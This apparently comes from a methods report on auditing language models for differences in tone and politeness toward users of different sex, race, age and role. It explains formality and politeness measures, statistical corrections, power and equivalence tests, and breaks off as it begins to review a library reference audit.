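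The measured bias also depends on how the product passes on the user's name. The study compared ChatGPT's memory with custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high with memory, even though the requests and names were of the same kind. This is probably because ChatGPT presents the profile with a warning that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests. The researchers published this text so that others could reproduce the custom-instructions version through the API, but they say that memory can't be simulated exactly there. An outsider who followed their instructions would therefore have measured about half the bias that the model showed with memory.

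OpenAI's study used real requests but generated new replies to them under substituted names, so even it did not measure the service that real women and men received. It stopped after the first reply because a different reply could have changed what the user wrote next. The results in the GPT-5.5 card also come from offline tests, except where OpenAI notes otherwise. Only OpenAI can compare the replies its users actually receive, and it would have to separate the effect of who they are from the effect of what they ask.

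## How are formality and politeness measured in a reply?

To measure politeness or formality, an auditor needs a definition of it and a way to score it. A classifier can show that women and men get different replies, but not whose replies are politer or more formal. Researchers have tried word counts, parts of speech, trained classifiers and ratings by language models. These measures can rank the same two replies in opposite orders, partly because politeness and formality are different things.

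### Two concepts that can part company

Most research on politeness builds on the work of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (*Politeness*, 1987). They start from "face", the self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and appreciated, and negative face is the wish to be free from impositions. As Zhao and Hawkins (2025) explain in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, positive politeness affirms the listener, for instance with a compliment, while negative politeness reduces the imposition, for instance with a hedge or an indirect question. "Great question, Sarah!" is positive politeness, and "Sorry to trouble you, but could you tell me which year you mean?" is negative politeness.

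The definition of formality is disputed. In *Formality of Language*, Heylighen and Dewaele (1999) quote the anthropologist Judith Irvine, who objected in 1979 that people call language formal because it occurs in formal situations, whatever the language itself is like. She found the term "so general that it is not very useful as an analytic tool".

In 1988, the linguist Douglas Biber measured many features of English texts and looked for those whose frequencies rose and fell together. The strongest pattern separated "involved" texts, with many pronouns, verbs and adverbs, from "informational" texts, with many nouns and prepositions. Telephone conversations were the most involved and official documents the most informational. Linguists call language varieties like these, each suited to a kind of situation, registers.

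Heylighen and Dewaele explain this pattern by how much a text relies on its context. To understand "I'll see him tomorrow", a reader must know who is speaking, about whom and on what day, whereas almost anyone can understand "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999". Heylighen and Dewaele call this explicitness deep formality and distinguish it from surface formality, which means following conventions for their own sake. An opening such as "Dear Professor Chen" is mostly surface formality, since the professor already knows whom the email is for.

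A reply that opens with "Dear Professor Chen" can still be cold, and "Happy to help!" is polite but informal. At work, however, the two qualities often go together. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 257 Americans rewrite emails from the energy company Enron to sound "more polite in a work setting". One program scored the new versions 27% higher on politeness, and another scored them 88% higher on formality. The participants had apparently used formality to be polite, although the second program may also have mistaken courtesy for formality. (The percentages come from different scales, so they don't show that formality rose more than politeness.)

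### Counting politeness markers

The simplest measure of politeness is the number of markers per 100 words:

marker rate = 100 × (number of politeness markers) / (number of words)

The rate of politeness markers per 100 words is easy to calculate and check, but it depends on the length of the reply. One "thank you" gives a rate of 2 in a 50-word reply and 0.5 in a 200-word reply. If a model thanks everyone once but writes longer replies to men, its replies to men will appear less polite. An auditor can avoid this by also reporting the share of replies that contain each marker.

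It is less obvious which words belong on the list. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) tested candidates against human judgement. It used more than 10,000 requests that Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had sent one another. Five Americans rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", as if a co-worker had emailed it. The rated requests make up the Stanford Politeness Corpus. The table shows the average rating of Wikipedia requests that contained certain markers, on a scale where 0 is the average request and the standard deviation is 0.7.

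| Marker | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 |
| "Please" within a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could you…" | 0.47 |
| Greeting | "Hey, I just tried to…" | 0.43 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with…" | 0.14 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
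| "You" at the start | "You've reverted yourself" | −0.30 |
| Stress on facts | "In fact you did link…" | −0.38 |

If every "please" is counted as polite, "Please do not remove warnings" is too, although people rated requests that begin with "please" as less polite than average. Hedges are only a weak sign of politeness. The average ratings also don't show how much a marker adds by itself, because polite people tend to use several at once.

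These ratings describe requests, whereas an audit scores replies. "Please let me know if you need anything else" starts with "please" but makes an offer, not a demand. "You can find the book on the third floor" starts with "you" but is helpful. Brown and Levinson's theory predicts such differences because a request imposes on the reader and an answer mostly doesn't. An auditor should therefore have people rate a sample of actual replies before relying on a list of markers from another setting.

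### The F-measure of formality

Heylighen and Dewaele turned their idea of deep formality into a formula. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles tend to make a text explicit, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections tend to tie it to its context. (Verbs belong to the second group because their tense and subject point to a particular time and person.) With each term as a percentage of all words, the F-measure is:

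F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

The result lies between 0 and 100 and equals the average over all words in the text when words from the explicit categories count as 100, words from the context-dependent categories count as 0, and other words, such as conjunctions, count as 50.

The F-measure separates types of text well. Using a simplified version without articles or interjections, Heylighen and Dewaele obtained scores of 36 for English phone conversations, 47 for imaginative writing and 61 for informational writing. They found similar rankings in Dutch and Italian. But an audit compares replies of the same type, which differ much less in formality, so the measure may not distinguish a slightly formal email from a slightly informal one.

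Software also differs in how it applies the formula. A function called *formality* divides by the number of words in the eight categories rather than by all words, so conjunctions don't affect the score. The difference is usually small, but auditors need to use the same version when they compare their figures with someone else's.

### Scoring two replies

Here are two invented replies to the email about the Tigers, each 20 words long:

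- **Reply A:** "Dear Professor Chen, The history of the name is in the archives of the university. Requests for copies require approval."
- **Reply B:** "Hello Sarah! Thank you for your great question. I will gladly help you. Please write again if you need anything."

Suppose the list of politeness markers consists of "dear", "hello", "thank", "please" and "gladly". The counts are:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
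|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 9 | 2 |
| Adjectives | 1 | 1 |
| Prepositions | 4 | 1 |
| Articles | 4 | 0 |
| Pronouns | 0 | 6 |
| Verbs | 2 | 5 |
| Adverbs | 0 | 2 |
| Interjections | 0 | 2 |
| Conjunctions | 0 | 1 |
| Politeness markers | 1 | 4 |

Each word makes up 5% of its reply, so the marker rates are 5 for Reply A and 20 for Reply B. The F-measures are:

F(A) = (45 + 5 + 20 + 20 − 0 − 10 − 0 − 0 + 100) / 2 = 90

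F(B) = (10 + 5 + 5 + 0 − 30 − 25 − 10 − 10 + 100) / 2 = 22.5

Reply A is more formal and Reply B is more polite, so both measures give a sensible ranking. An auditor who treated formality as a sign of respect would conclude that Professor Chen got the better treatment, while one who counted politeness markers would conclude that Sarah did. Reply B also fails to answer the question, which neither score measures.

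The F-measure can also conflict with most people's sense of formality. "Great stuff on the Tigers in a box at the archives!" scores 100, because every word is an adjective, noun, preposition or article. "We should be most grateful if you would kindly write before you visit" scores about 15, because it consists mainly of pronouns, verbs and adverbs. Heylighen and Dewaele warn that single-sentence scores are only illustrations and that a reliable score probably needs a few hundred words. But a longer text would not solve this problem, because polite English phrases often use pronouns and verbs. The F-measure largely misses surface formality, which is what many people notice in an email. *Variation in the contextuality of language* (Heylighen and Dewaele, 2002), a later version of their work, presents it as a measure of "contextuality", which is a more accurate name.

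### Why greetings matter so much in short replies

Changing "Hello Sarah" to "Dear Sarah" replaces an interjection, which counts as 0, with an adjective, which counts as 100. This raises the F-measure of a reply of *n* words by 100/*n* points, which is 5 points for 20 words, 2 points for 50 words and half a point for 200 words. If a model writes "Dear" more often to women and otherwise treats everyone alike, its replies to women will score as more formal, by an amount that depends on the length of the replies.

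Averaging over thousands of replies reduces the random error in short texts, so the warning about a few hundred words matters less for a large audit than for a single email. But averaging does not remove the effect of the greeting, which pushes the score in the same direction every time. The simplest remedy is to score the greeting and closing separately from the body. If the gap disappears from the body, the auditor can report a difference in greetings, which is clearer than a difference of 0.7 points in formality.

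Greeting a user by name can also raise a reply's F-measure. If the other 30 words of a reply score 55, adding "Dear Professor Chen", three words that each count as 100, raises the score to 59.1. Adding "Dear Sarah", two such words, raises it to 57.8. When users differ in role, the auditor should score the replies both with and without titles and names.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have rated, so its designer doesn't have to decide how much each word should count. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained one to separate the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. Guessing would be right half the time, while the classifier was right for 83.8% of Wikipedia requests, close to the 86.7% that a new group of human raters achieved.

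A politeness classifier trained on Wikipedia requests was right for only 67.5% of requests from Stack Exchange, compared with 80.9% for human raters. Both sites contain requests between members of an online community. Chatbot replies differ more from the training data than Stack Exchange requests do, so the classifier could be even less accurate on them.

Mistakes like these can hide a difference between groups. Suppose the classifier labels replies as polite or impolite, and its accuracy *a* is the same for both labels and for all users. Then:

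measured gap = (2*a* − 1) × true gap

If women get polite replies 10 percentage points more often than men, a classifier with 83.8% accuracy will show a gap of 6.8 points, and one with 67.5% accuracy will show a gap of 3.5 points. If a classifier makes different mistakes for different groups, perhaps because the users' names affect its output, it can also show a gap where none exists.

The test also left out the middle half of the requests, on which raters usually disagreed. All five raters agreed on whether a Wikipedia request was polite or impolite for 62% of requests in the bottom quarter and 51% in the top quarter, but for only 8% and 3% in the two middle quarters. The differences an audit looks for, such as "Thanks for your email" versus "Thank you for your email", probably fall in this middle range.

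### Scores from word lists

Social scientists often use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program with more than 100 lists of words. For each list, it calculates the share of the words in a text that appear on it. It also combines lists into summary scores. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, used it on 1,400 recommendation letters that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in 2023 for people with men's and women's names. They describe two of these scores:

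analytic = articles + prepositions − pronouns − auxiliary verbs − adverbs − conjunctions − negations

clout = "we" words + "you" words + social words − "I" words − swear words − negations − words that draw distinctions

The analytic score closely resembles the F-measure and would rank Reply A above Reply B for much the same reasons. Clout is meant to measure status and confidence. "You can find it in our archives" would raise the clout score, and "I don't know" would lower it.

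The same name can refer to different measures. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, also report a clout score, which they describe as derived from LIWC, but they calculate it from the numbers of confident and tentative words:

clout = 100 × confident / (confident + tentative + 1)

In this formula, "we" and "you" don't affect the score and "perhaps" lowers it, so a gap in one version of clout would not confirm a gap in the other.

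### Courtesy to the user or courtesy in a draft

When a user asks a chatbot to draft a message, the reply can include polite phrases for both the user and the message's recipient. Van Koevering and Field print two replies to requests for an email about a team's mid-year review. One starts with the subject line and "Dear Team". The other opens with "I'd be happy to help", addressed to the user, and then gives a draft that includes "I hope this email finds you well", addressed to the team.

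A word count over the whole reply mixes the model's note to the user with the draft it writes for them. Suppose Sarah and Malik each get the same 120-word draft with five politeness markers. Sarah's reply opens with a friendly 20-word note that has two more markers, and Malik's opens with a curt 20-word note that has none.

| Markers per 100 words | Sarah | Malik |
|---|---|---|
| Note to the user | 10.0 | 0.0 |
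| Draft | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole reply | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The model was courteous to only one of the users, but the overall rates look fairly similar. The rates can also show a difference in courtesy where there is none. If the model is equally friendly to both users but writes a more deferential draft for Sarah, the overall rates will make it look as if the model treats her more politely. In fact it has made her sound more deferential to other people, which may put her at a disadvantage.

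The type of document requested can also affect a politeness score more than anything else does. When Van Koevering and Field counted politeness markers in whole replies from GPT-4, the markers made up about 1.1% of the replies to requests for emails and 0.4% of the replies to requests for job applications. Emails usually contain more greetings and thanks than job applications do, so this difference doesn't mean that GPT-4 was less polite to job applicants.

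An auditor studying how a model treats its users can avoid the problem by asking questions that don't call for a draft, as the library audits did. Otherwise, the auditor has to separate any draft from the rest of the reply before scoring. A subject line or salutation often marks where a draft begins, and a language model can label the harder cases if a person checks a sample. The example phrases in the career-advice audit also need to be separated out. Differences between drafts are still worth reporting, but as differences in what the model writes on a user's behalf.

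### When nearly every reply is courteous

Kaplan and colleagues planned to compare the emotional tone of ChatGPT's recommendation letters, but had to drop this measure because nearly every letter scored 0.99. This is a ceiling effect, in which almost all texts score at or near the maximum and the measure cannot distinguish them. The letters may still have differed in warmth.

Ordinary chatbot replies probably cause the same problem. In *Bias Beneath the Tone*, Bodara, Mushfiq and Siddiqui (2025) generated conversations without asking for any particular tone, and report that the replies were consistently polite or positive. Their evidence is stronger for "positive" than for "polite", because they labelled tone with a model trained to recognise sentiment. A reply such as "I'm sorry, but unfortunately we no longer have that book" is polite but negative. They also found that polite disagreement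 and cautionary advice were among the hardest replies to classify.

When almost every reply contains a courteous phrase, an important difference between groups can look trivial. If 99% of replies to one group and 98% of replies to another contain such a phrase, the gap is one percentage point, but the second group is twice as likely to get a reply without one. An auditor can report both the gap and the ratio, and read the replies that lack a courteous phrase, which may include the only rude replies in the audit.

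A judge can also compare replies in pairs and prefer one even if both would get top marks for politeness separately. This may explain why, in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, GPT-4o's politeness ratings did not differ significantly between women and men, but its pairwise comparisons showed slightly friendlier career advice for women.

### Does a politer score mean a better reply?

Zhao and Hawkins compared how people and models use politeness. In one of their scenarios, John has just given a presentation and asks Chris what it was like. The scenario gives Chris's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and sometimes a goal, such as being informative or making John feel good. The researchers had 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) write what Chris would say. Another 156 people then compared the replies and preferred the model's reply in 66% of cases.

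The researchers also used two language models to label the politeness strategies in each reply, then corrected the labels by hand. People and models both used more positive politeness when Chris liked the presentation. In those cases, people tended to use less negative politeness, such as hedging, while the models used more of it than people did. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that listeners could take such hedged praise as less favourable than it was meant to be.

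The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the replies people preferred and those they rejected, which is the more important result for an audit. A higher count of politeness strategies is therefore weak evidence that a user would prefer the reply. But the study covered short comments on performances and asked which reply people preferred, not which was more polite, so its results may not apply to a library email.

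Hedges are especially hard to interpret. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues found that GPT-4 hedged more in its career advice to younger US-born men than to older US-born women. On Brown and Levinson's theory, this could mean that the model was more polite to the younger men because it avoided telling them what to do. It could also mean that the model was less confident in its advice to them, or less helpful. A hedge such as "The book might be in storage" may also just be accurate. Counting hedges doesn't distinguish these cases, so an auditor has to read the sentences before calling a difference in hedging good or bad for the user.

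### Who decides what is polite?

People's backgrounds also affect how polite they find a text. Pei and Jurgens collected 25,042 ratings of the original and rewritten Enron emails from 506 people in the United States. Agreement between raters was moderate to low, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the same email 0.19 points higher than Asian participants did, and White participants rated it 0.06 points higher. People with a college degree rated emails 0.15 points lower than people who had only finished high school, and women rated them 0.04 points lower than men did. The differences by age were larger, with some older groups giving ratings 0.3 points higher than people aged 18 to 25.

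For comparison, rewriting the emails to be more polite raised the average rating from 2.8 to 3.6. The raters' backgrounds therefore affected the ratings less than the wording did, but still enough to matter in an audit that looks for small differences.

Differences between raters affect the comparison of replies to women and men only if the raters disagree about particular phrases. Suppose some find "Hi Sarah" friendly and others find it disrespectful, and the model writes it mostly to women. Whether the replies to women score as more polite then depends on who rates those replies. If one group of raters instead gives every reply 0.2 points more, the difference between replies to women and replies to men stays the same. The figures from Pei and Jurgens describe this overall leniency and don't show how often raters disagree about particular phrases.

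Language models' politeness ratings may also reflect some people's views more than others'. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1 8B, rate the same emails, and compared each model's ratings with the average ratings from each group of people. All nine models' ratings were closer to those of White participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. Compared with White participants, the models' average error was 0.07 to 0.27 points larger for Black participants and 0.11 to 0.21 points larger for Asian participants.

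Part of this gap may come from the number of raters. About five White people rated each email on average, but only 2,222 of the 3,718 emails had any rating from a Black participant, and only 1,327 had one from an Asian participant. Many of the averages for these groups must come from one or two people, which makes them noisier. Suppose the groups agree perfectly about politeness, individual ratings vary around the shared view with a standard deviation of 0.9, the model's ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.8, and both errors are normally distributed. The model's rating will then differ from a group's average by 0.71 points on average when five people rated the email, 0.82 points when two did and 0.96 points when only one did. These differences would produce gaps of 0.11 to 0.25 points without any bias, about as large as those Sun and colleagues found.

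In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by comparing models with individual raters. They used the same politeness data, three other collections of rated texts and three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash). On politeness, the models again tended to agree more with White people and with women, though some of these differences were not significant. But the probability of agreement stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 across all the groups and datasets. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than any rater's background did. The models do seem to lean slightly towards White raters on politeness, but probably less than the first study suggests.

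Asking a model to judge politeness from a particular group's point of view does not reliably bring its ratings closer to that group's. When Sun and colleagues asked how polite a Black person would find an email, GPT-4's errors for Black participants grew by 0.13 points. The equivalent question about an Asian person reduced GPT-4's errors for Asian participants by 0.11 points but increased those of several other models. To learn whether different people would find the replies equally polite, an auditor has to ask those people, without telling them which user received which reply, and report each group's ratings separately.

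## How large must a difference in tone be before it is more than chance?

Even if users' identities have no effect on a model's replies, two groups of replies will almost never have the same average score for hedging or politeness. Whether chance could plausibly explain a gap depends on how many prompts and comparisons the auditor made and how much the replies vary. The career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, published in February 2026, is a good worked example because it reports enough detail for readers to check its conclusions.

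### The career-advice audit

The audit's eight synthetic users, who differed in age, sex and whether they were US-born or immigrants, each made the same 30 requests. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B each replied once to every prompt, giving 240 replies per model. Neither model refused any request.

Three of the four measures counted words from fixed lists: 18 hedges such as "might" and "it depends", 12 politeness markers such as "please" and "appreciate", and 15 negative terms such as "unlikely" and "risk". The fourth was a sentiment score from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

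To compare two users, the researchers took the difference between their scores for each request. They applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. They also calculated an effect size, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

The table shows their three significant results, and one that narrowly missed.

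| Model and measure | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | *d* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hedging | Younger US-born men | Older US-born women | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4, hedging | Younger immigrant men | Older US-born women | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.033 |
| Llama, sentiment | Younger immigrant men | Older immigrant women | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.047 |
| Llama, sentiment | Younger US-born men | Older immigrant women | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.070 |

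The gap in the last row is larger than the one above it but has a higher p-value. Its 95% confidence interval, which the researchers calculated by resampling the requests, runs from 0.05 to 0.44 and so excludes zero. Results this close to the threshold can depend on the choice of test.

The two models showed no shared pattern in politeness. Llama used the most politeness markers with older immigrant women and the fewest with younger men, while GPT-4 used the most with older immigrant men and younger immigrant women.

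### How many words lie behind the result?

If the hedging scores are counts per reply, not rates per 100 words, the main result is a difference between 12 hedges and 22. All 32 hedging and politeness averages are multiples of one thirtieth, rounded to two decimals. Only 30 in every 100 two-decimal numbers fit this pattern, so coincidence is very unlikely. If the hedging scores are rates, the counts would be about 18 and 34, which are still small.

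The example phrases in the required format can inflate the count of hedges as well as the count of polite words. "Could we discuss my salary?" contains a listed hedge, but it doesn't make the model's advice less confident.

### The problem of 224 comparisons

Eight users form 28 pairs, so four measures and two models give 28 × 4 × 2 = 224 tests. If identity had no effect, we would still expect about 5% of them, or 11, to give p-values below 0.05. The paper shows three such p-values, but it lists only the two largest gaps for each model in sentiment and in hedging, so the total is unknown.

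The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5%. For 224 tests the threshold is 0.00022, and for GPT-4's 28 hedging comparisons alone it is 0.0018. The p-value of 0.012 is well above both.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. As *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains, it controls the expected share of false positives among the significant results (the false discovery rate), not the chance of having any. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the calculation. Sort the *M* p-values from smallest to largest and multiply the one in position *j* by *M*/*j*. If a later p-value has a smaller result, use that one instead. Here is an invented example with five tests:

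| Original p-value | Bonferroni (p × 5) | Benjamini–Hochberg (p × 5/*j*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| 0.038 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.200 |

One result remains significant after the Bonferroni correction, and four do after Benjamini–Hochberg. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, a p-value of 0.012 among 28 tests can remain significant only if at least six others are about as small or many more are moderately small. The next p-value in the hedging table is 0.033.

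Bonferroni can be too strict here because the 28 comparisons overlap. If older US-born women happen to get few hedges, all seven comparisons that include them will show a gap. Allowing for this overlap still leaves little support for the main result. If the model treated all eight groups alike, and the group averages were roughly normal and equally variable, the largest of the 28 gaps would reach p = 0.012 about 19% of the time. The audit had eight sets of these comparisons (four measures for each of two models). If the sets were independent, at least one would produce a p-value this low about four times in five.

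Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call their work exploratory and "hypothesis-generating", which is fair given the evidence, and ask for replications. They are less careful in the abstract, where they report "systematic, model-specific disparities" without this caveat.

### Is it about young men, or about age?

The comparison with the lowest p-value changes two attributes at once, because younger men differ from older women in both age and sex. Adding up GPT-4's hedges, again reading the scores as counts, helps to separate the two:

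| Hedges in 60 replies | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 29 | 36 |
| Men | 28 | 45 |

Younger users got 81 hedges and older users 57, while men got 73 and women 65. If the effects of age and sex added together, younger men would have got 42.5 hedges. They got 45, so there is hardly any sign that GPT-4 treated young men differently beyond those two separate effects.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show how often auditors could make this mistake. Their audit asked models to judge invented Indian people rather than answer them, but the statistical problem is the same. Many audits report a special effect on a combination of identities when it differs from the average by more than either identity does alone. They tried this rule on 150 artificial datasets in which effects only added together. The rule wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations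 in each dataset. Their alternative, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects and corrects for the number of tests, flagged an average of 0.09. When they applied it to 13 open models, some real interactions remained, but in only 3.0% of combinations.

An age effect is therefore the better hypothesis to take from the career-advice audit. If hedges occurred independently and age made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 81 to 57 would occur about 5% of the time. But this comparison was chosen after seeing the data, and Llama's replies show no similar difference, with 38 hedges for younger users and 37 for older ones.

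A new audit could test the idea properly by choosing the comparison before collecting replies. Comparing all younger users with all older users would need one test instead of 28 and would use all 240 replies instead of 60. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for auditing how models treat their users. It recommends choosing the measures in advance too, so that auditors can't report only those that show a difference. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues chose their word lists beforehand but compared every pair of identities.

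Nobody can repeat the GPT-4 half exactly, because the version tested went offline on 26 March 2026, according to a user's post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Other researchers can still repeat the Llama half because Llama's weights are public.

### How many prompts does an audit need?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same prompts, and it works equally well for comparing two synthetic users. The number of paired prompts is:

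*N* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / *d*)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a significance threshold of 0.05, and *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. To detect *d* = 0.5, an auditor needs (2.802/0.5)² = 31.4, or 32 prompts. To detect *d* = 0.2, the auditor needs (2.802/0.2)² = 196.3, or 197 prompts. (A t-test needs about two more in each case.) Correcting for more tests raises *z*₁ and therefore the number of prompts:

| Tests in the Bonferroni correction | Prompts for *d* = 0.5 | Prompts for *d* = 0.2 |
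|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 197 |
| 3 | 42 | 262 |
| 28 | 63 | 394 |
| 224 | 83 | 514 |

In GPT-4's hedging results, the standard deviation of the differences was about 0.67, so an effect of 0.5 means one extra hedge in every three replies, and an effect of 0.2 means one in every seven or eight.

With 30 prompts, a single test has about a 75% chance of detecting *d* = 0.5, so the paper's claim of adequate power for effects of that size is roughly right for one comparison. After a Bonferroni correction for 224 tests, the chance falls below 20%. The chance of detecting *d* = 0.2 is only about 19% even without a correction. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a larger audit of models that simulate survey respondents, used 100 pairs and could detect an effect of 0.28 in a single test, but only effects of about 0.5 after correction. Its estimated effect of changing the respondent's gender was 0.12,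 below both thresholds.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, explains that a small study can find a modest effect significant only when chance has inflated it. With 30 prompts, a t-test requires an observed *d* of at least 0.37 for significance, so a true effect of 0.2 would have to appear nearly twice as large as it is. The reported 0.50 is also the largest of 28, which makes it even more likely to be an overestimate.

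Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call their effects small to medium, following the usual convention for *d*. But Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that there are no established benchmarks for the paired version, which grows as the two sets of scores become more closely correlated. In Brysbaert's example, ten people recognised words 17 milliseconds faster under one condition than another. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation of the differences gives a *d* of 0.96, but using the ordinary standard deviation gives 0.31. An auditor should therefore report the plain gap, such as the difference in hedges per reply, alongside *d*.

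### Separating identity from random variation

Repeated replies to the same prompt show how much of a gap in tone could come from the model's random choice of words. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured this randomness in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and collecting 100 replies to each version from each model. Differences between replies to the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variation in the number of ideas, eight times as much as the wording did. For the originality of the ideas, they accounted for 11%, less than a third of the wording's share. The figure for tone could be within this range or outside it, so an auditor has to measure it. Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the problem, since *ReasonBENCH* (2025)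 found that scores on reasoning tasks still varied between runs.

Haase and colleagues separated these sources with a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats some effects as random draws from a larger population. An auditor could adapt it as follows:

*Y* = μ + α + β + γ + ε

*Y* is the score of one reply, and μ is the overall average. α is the effect of the user's identity, β is the effect of the request, and γ allows the effect of identity to differ between requests. ε is the variation among replies to the same prompt. γ and ε cannot be separated with only one reply per prompt.

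Averaging repeated replies before testing is a simpler way to avoid counting them as independent evidence. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reduced about two billion data points to one average for each named entity, so the sample size was the number of entities. An auditor of tone can likewise average the replies to each request.

### When can an auditor say there is no difference?

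A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two groups get equal treatment. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues acknowledge this for tone, but conclude from the lack of refusals that both models gave "uniform access". With no refusals in 30 replies to a given user, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

An equivalence test can support a claim of no meaningful difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference above the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out an equally large difference in the opposite direction. Both tests are significant at the 0.05 level when the 90% confidence interval for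 the difference lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

Combining this with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. In these invented results, the auditor has decided that a gap of up to 3 percentage points in the use of "Dear" is negligible:

| Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.6 to 2.6 | −0.3 to 2.3 | No meaningful difference |
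| 2 points | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | A real difference, but a negligible one |
| 6 points | 3.1 to 8.9 | 3.5 to 8.5 | A real difference that may matter |
| 2 points | −1.9 to 5.9 | −1.3 to 5.3 | Unresolved |

GPT-4's largest gap in sentiment was between replies to older and younger US-born men. Replies to the older men scored 0.12 higher, with a 90% interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.25. This gap is unresolved because the interval includes zero and, with a margin of 0.1, also includes gaps large enough to matter.

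Showing that a difference is negligible takes even more data than detecting one. Brysbaert calculates that an auditor needs 215 pairs to show that *d* lies between −0.2 and 0.2 if the true effect is zero. With 30 pairs, the narrowest margin an audit could establish with 80% power is about 0.53, larger than any effect Amiri-Margavi and colleagues tabulated.

The answer depends largely on the margin within which a difference counts as negligible, so the auditor has to justify that margin before seeing the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points to compare eight similar models, because the gap between those models and a better-performing group was 30 to 48 points. It also repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7 points. When researchers have no better basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that their study had enough power to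 detect. That would be a poor rule for a fairness audit, since a smaller audit would get a wider margin and could dismiss larger gaps as negligible. A better method would be to show people pairs of replies and find out how large a difference in tone has to be before they notice or mind it.

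## What did the library reference audit find, and do its conclusions hold?

In July 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that six language models gave library users of every race much the same replies, that only one model treated women and men differently, and that all six adjusted their replies to the user's role. They interpreted this adjustment as professional rather than discriminatory. Their evidence that models respond to role is strong, but their evidence on race is much weaker than they suggest. The models' wording for each role also doesn't fit a single professional norm.

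### The protocol and its results

The audit covered three models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1 8B, Google's Gemma-2 9B and Mistral AI's Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). The six roles came from the categories that Montana State University uses to log reference questions. Wang and colleagues analysed 14,476 replies, whose average length ranged from 163 words for Claude to 427 for Gemini.

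They call their two-phase method the Fairness Evaluation Protocol. In the first phase, three diagnostic classifiers predict the user's race, sex or role. If at least one classifier does significantly better than chance, the auditors fit a further logistic regression to find the words responsible. A word counts if its coefficient is significant after a Bonferroni correction and is above 0.69 or below -0.69. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the word at least doubles or halves the odds that the user belongs to a particular group.

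The table shows the range of the three classifiers' accuracy, in percentage points above chance. An asterisk means Wang and colleagues marked at least one of the three results as significant.

| Model | Race (chance 16.7%) | Sex (chance 50%) | Role (chance 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
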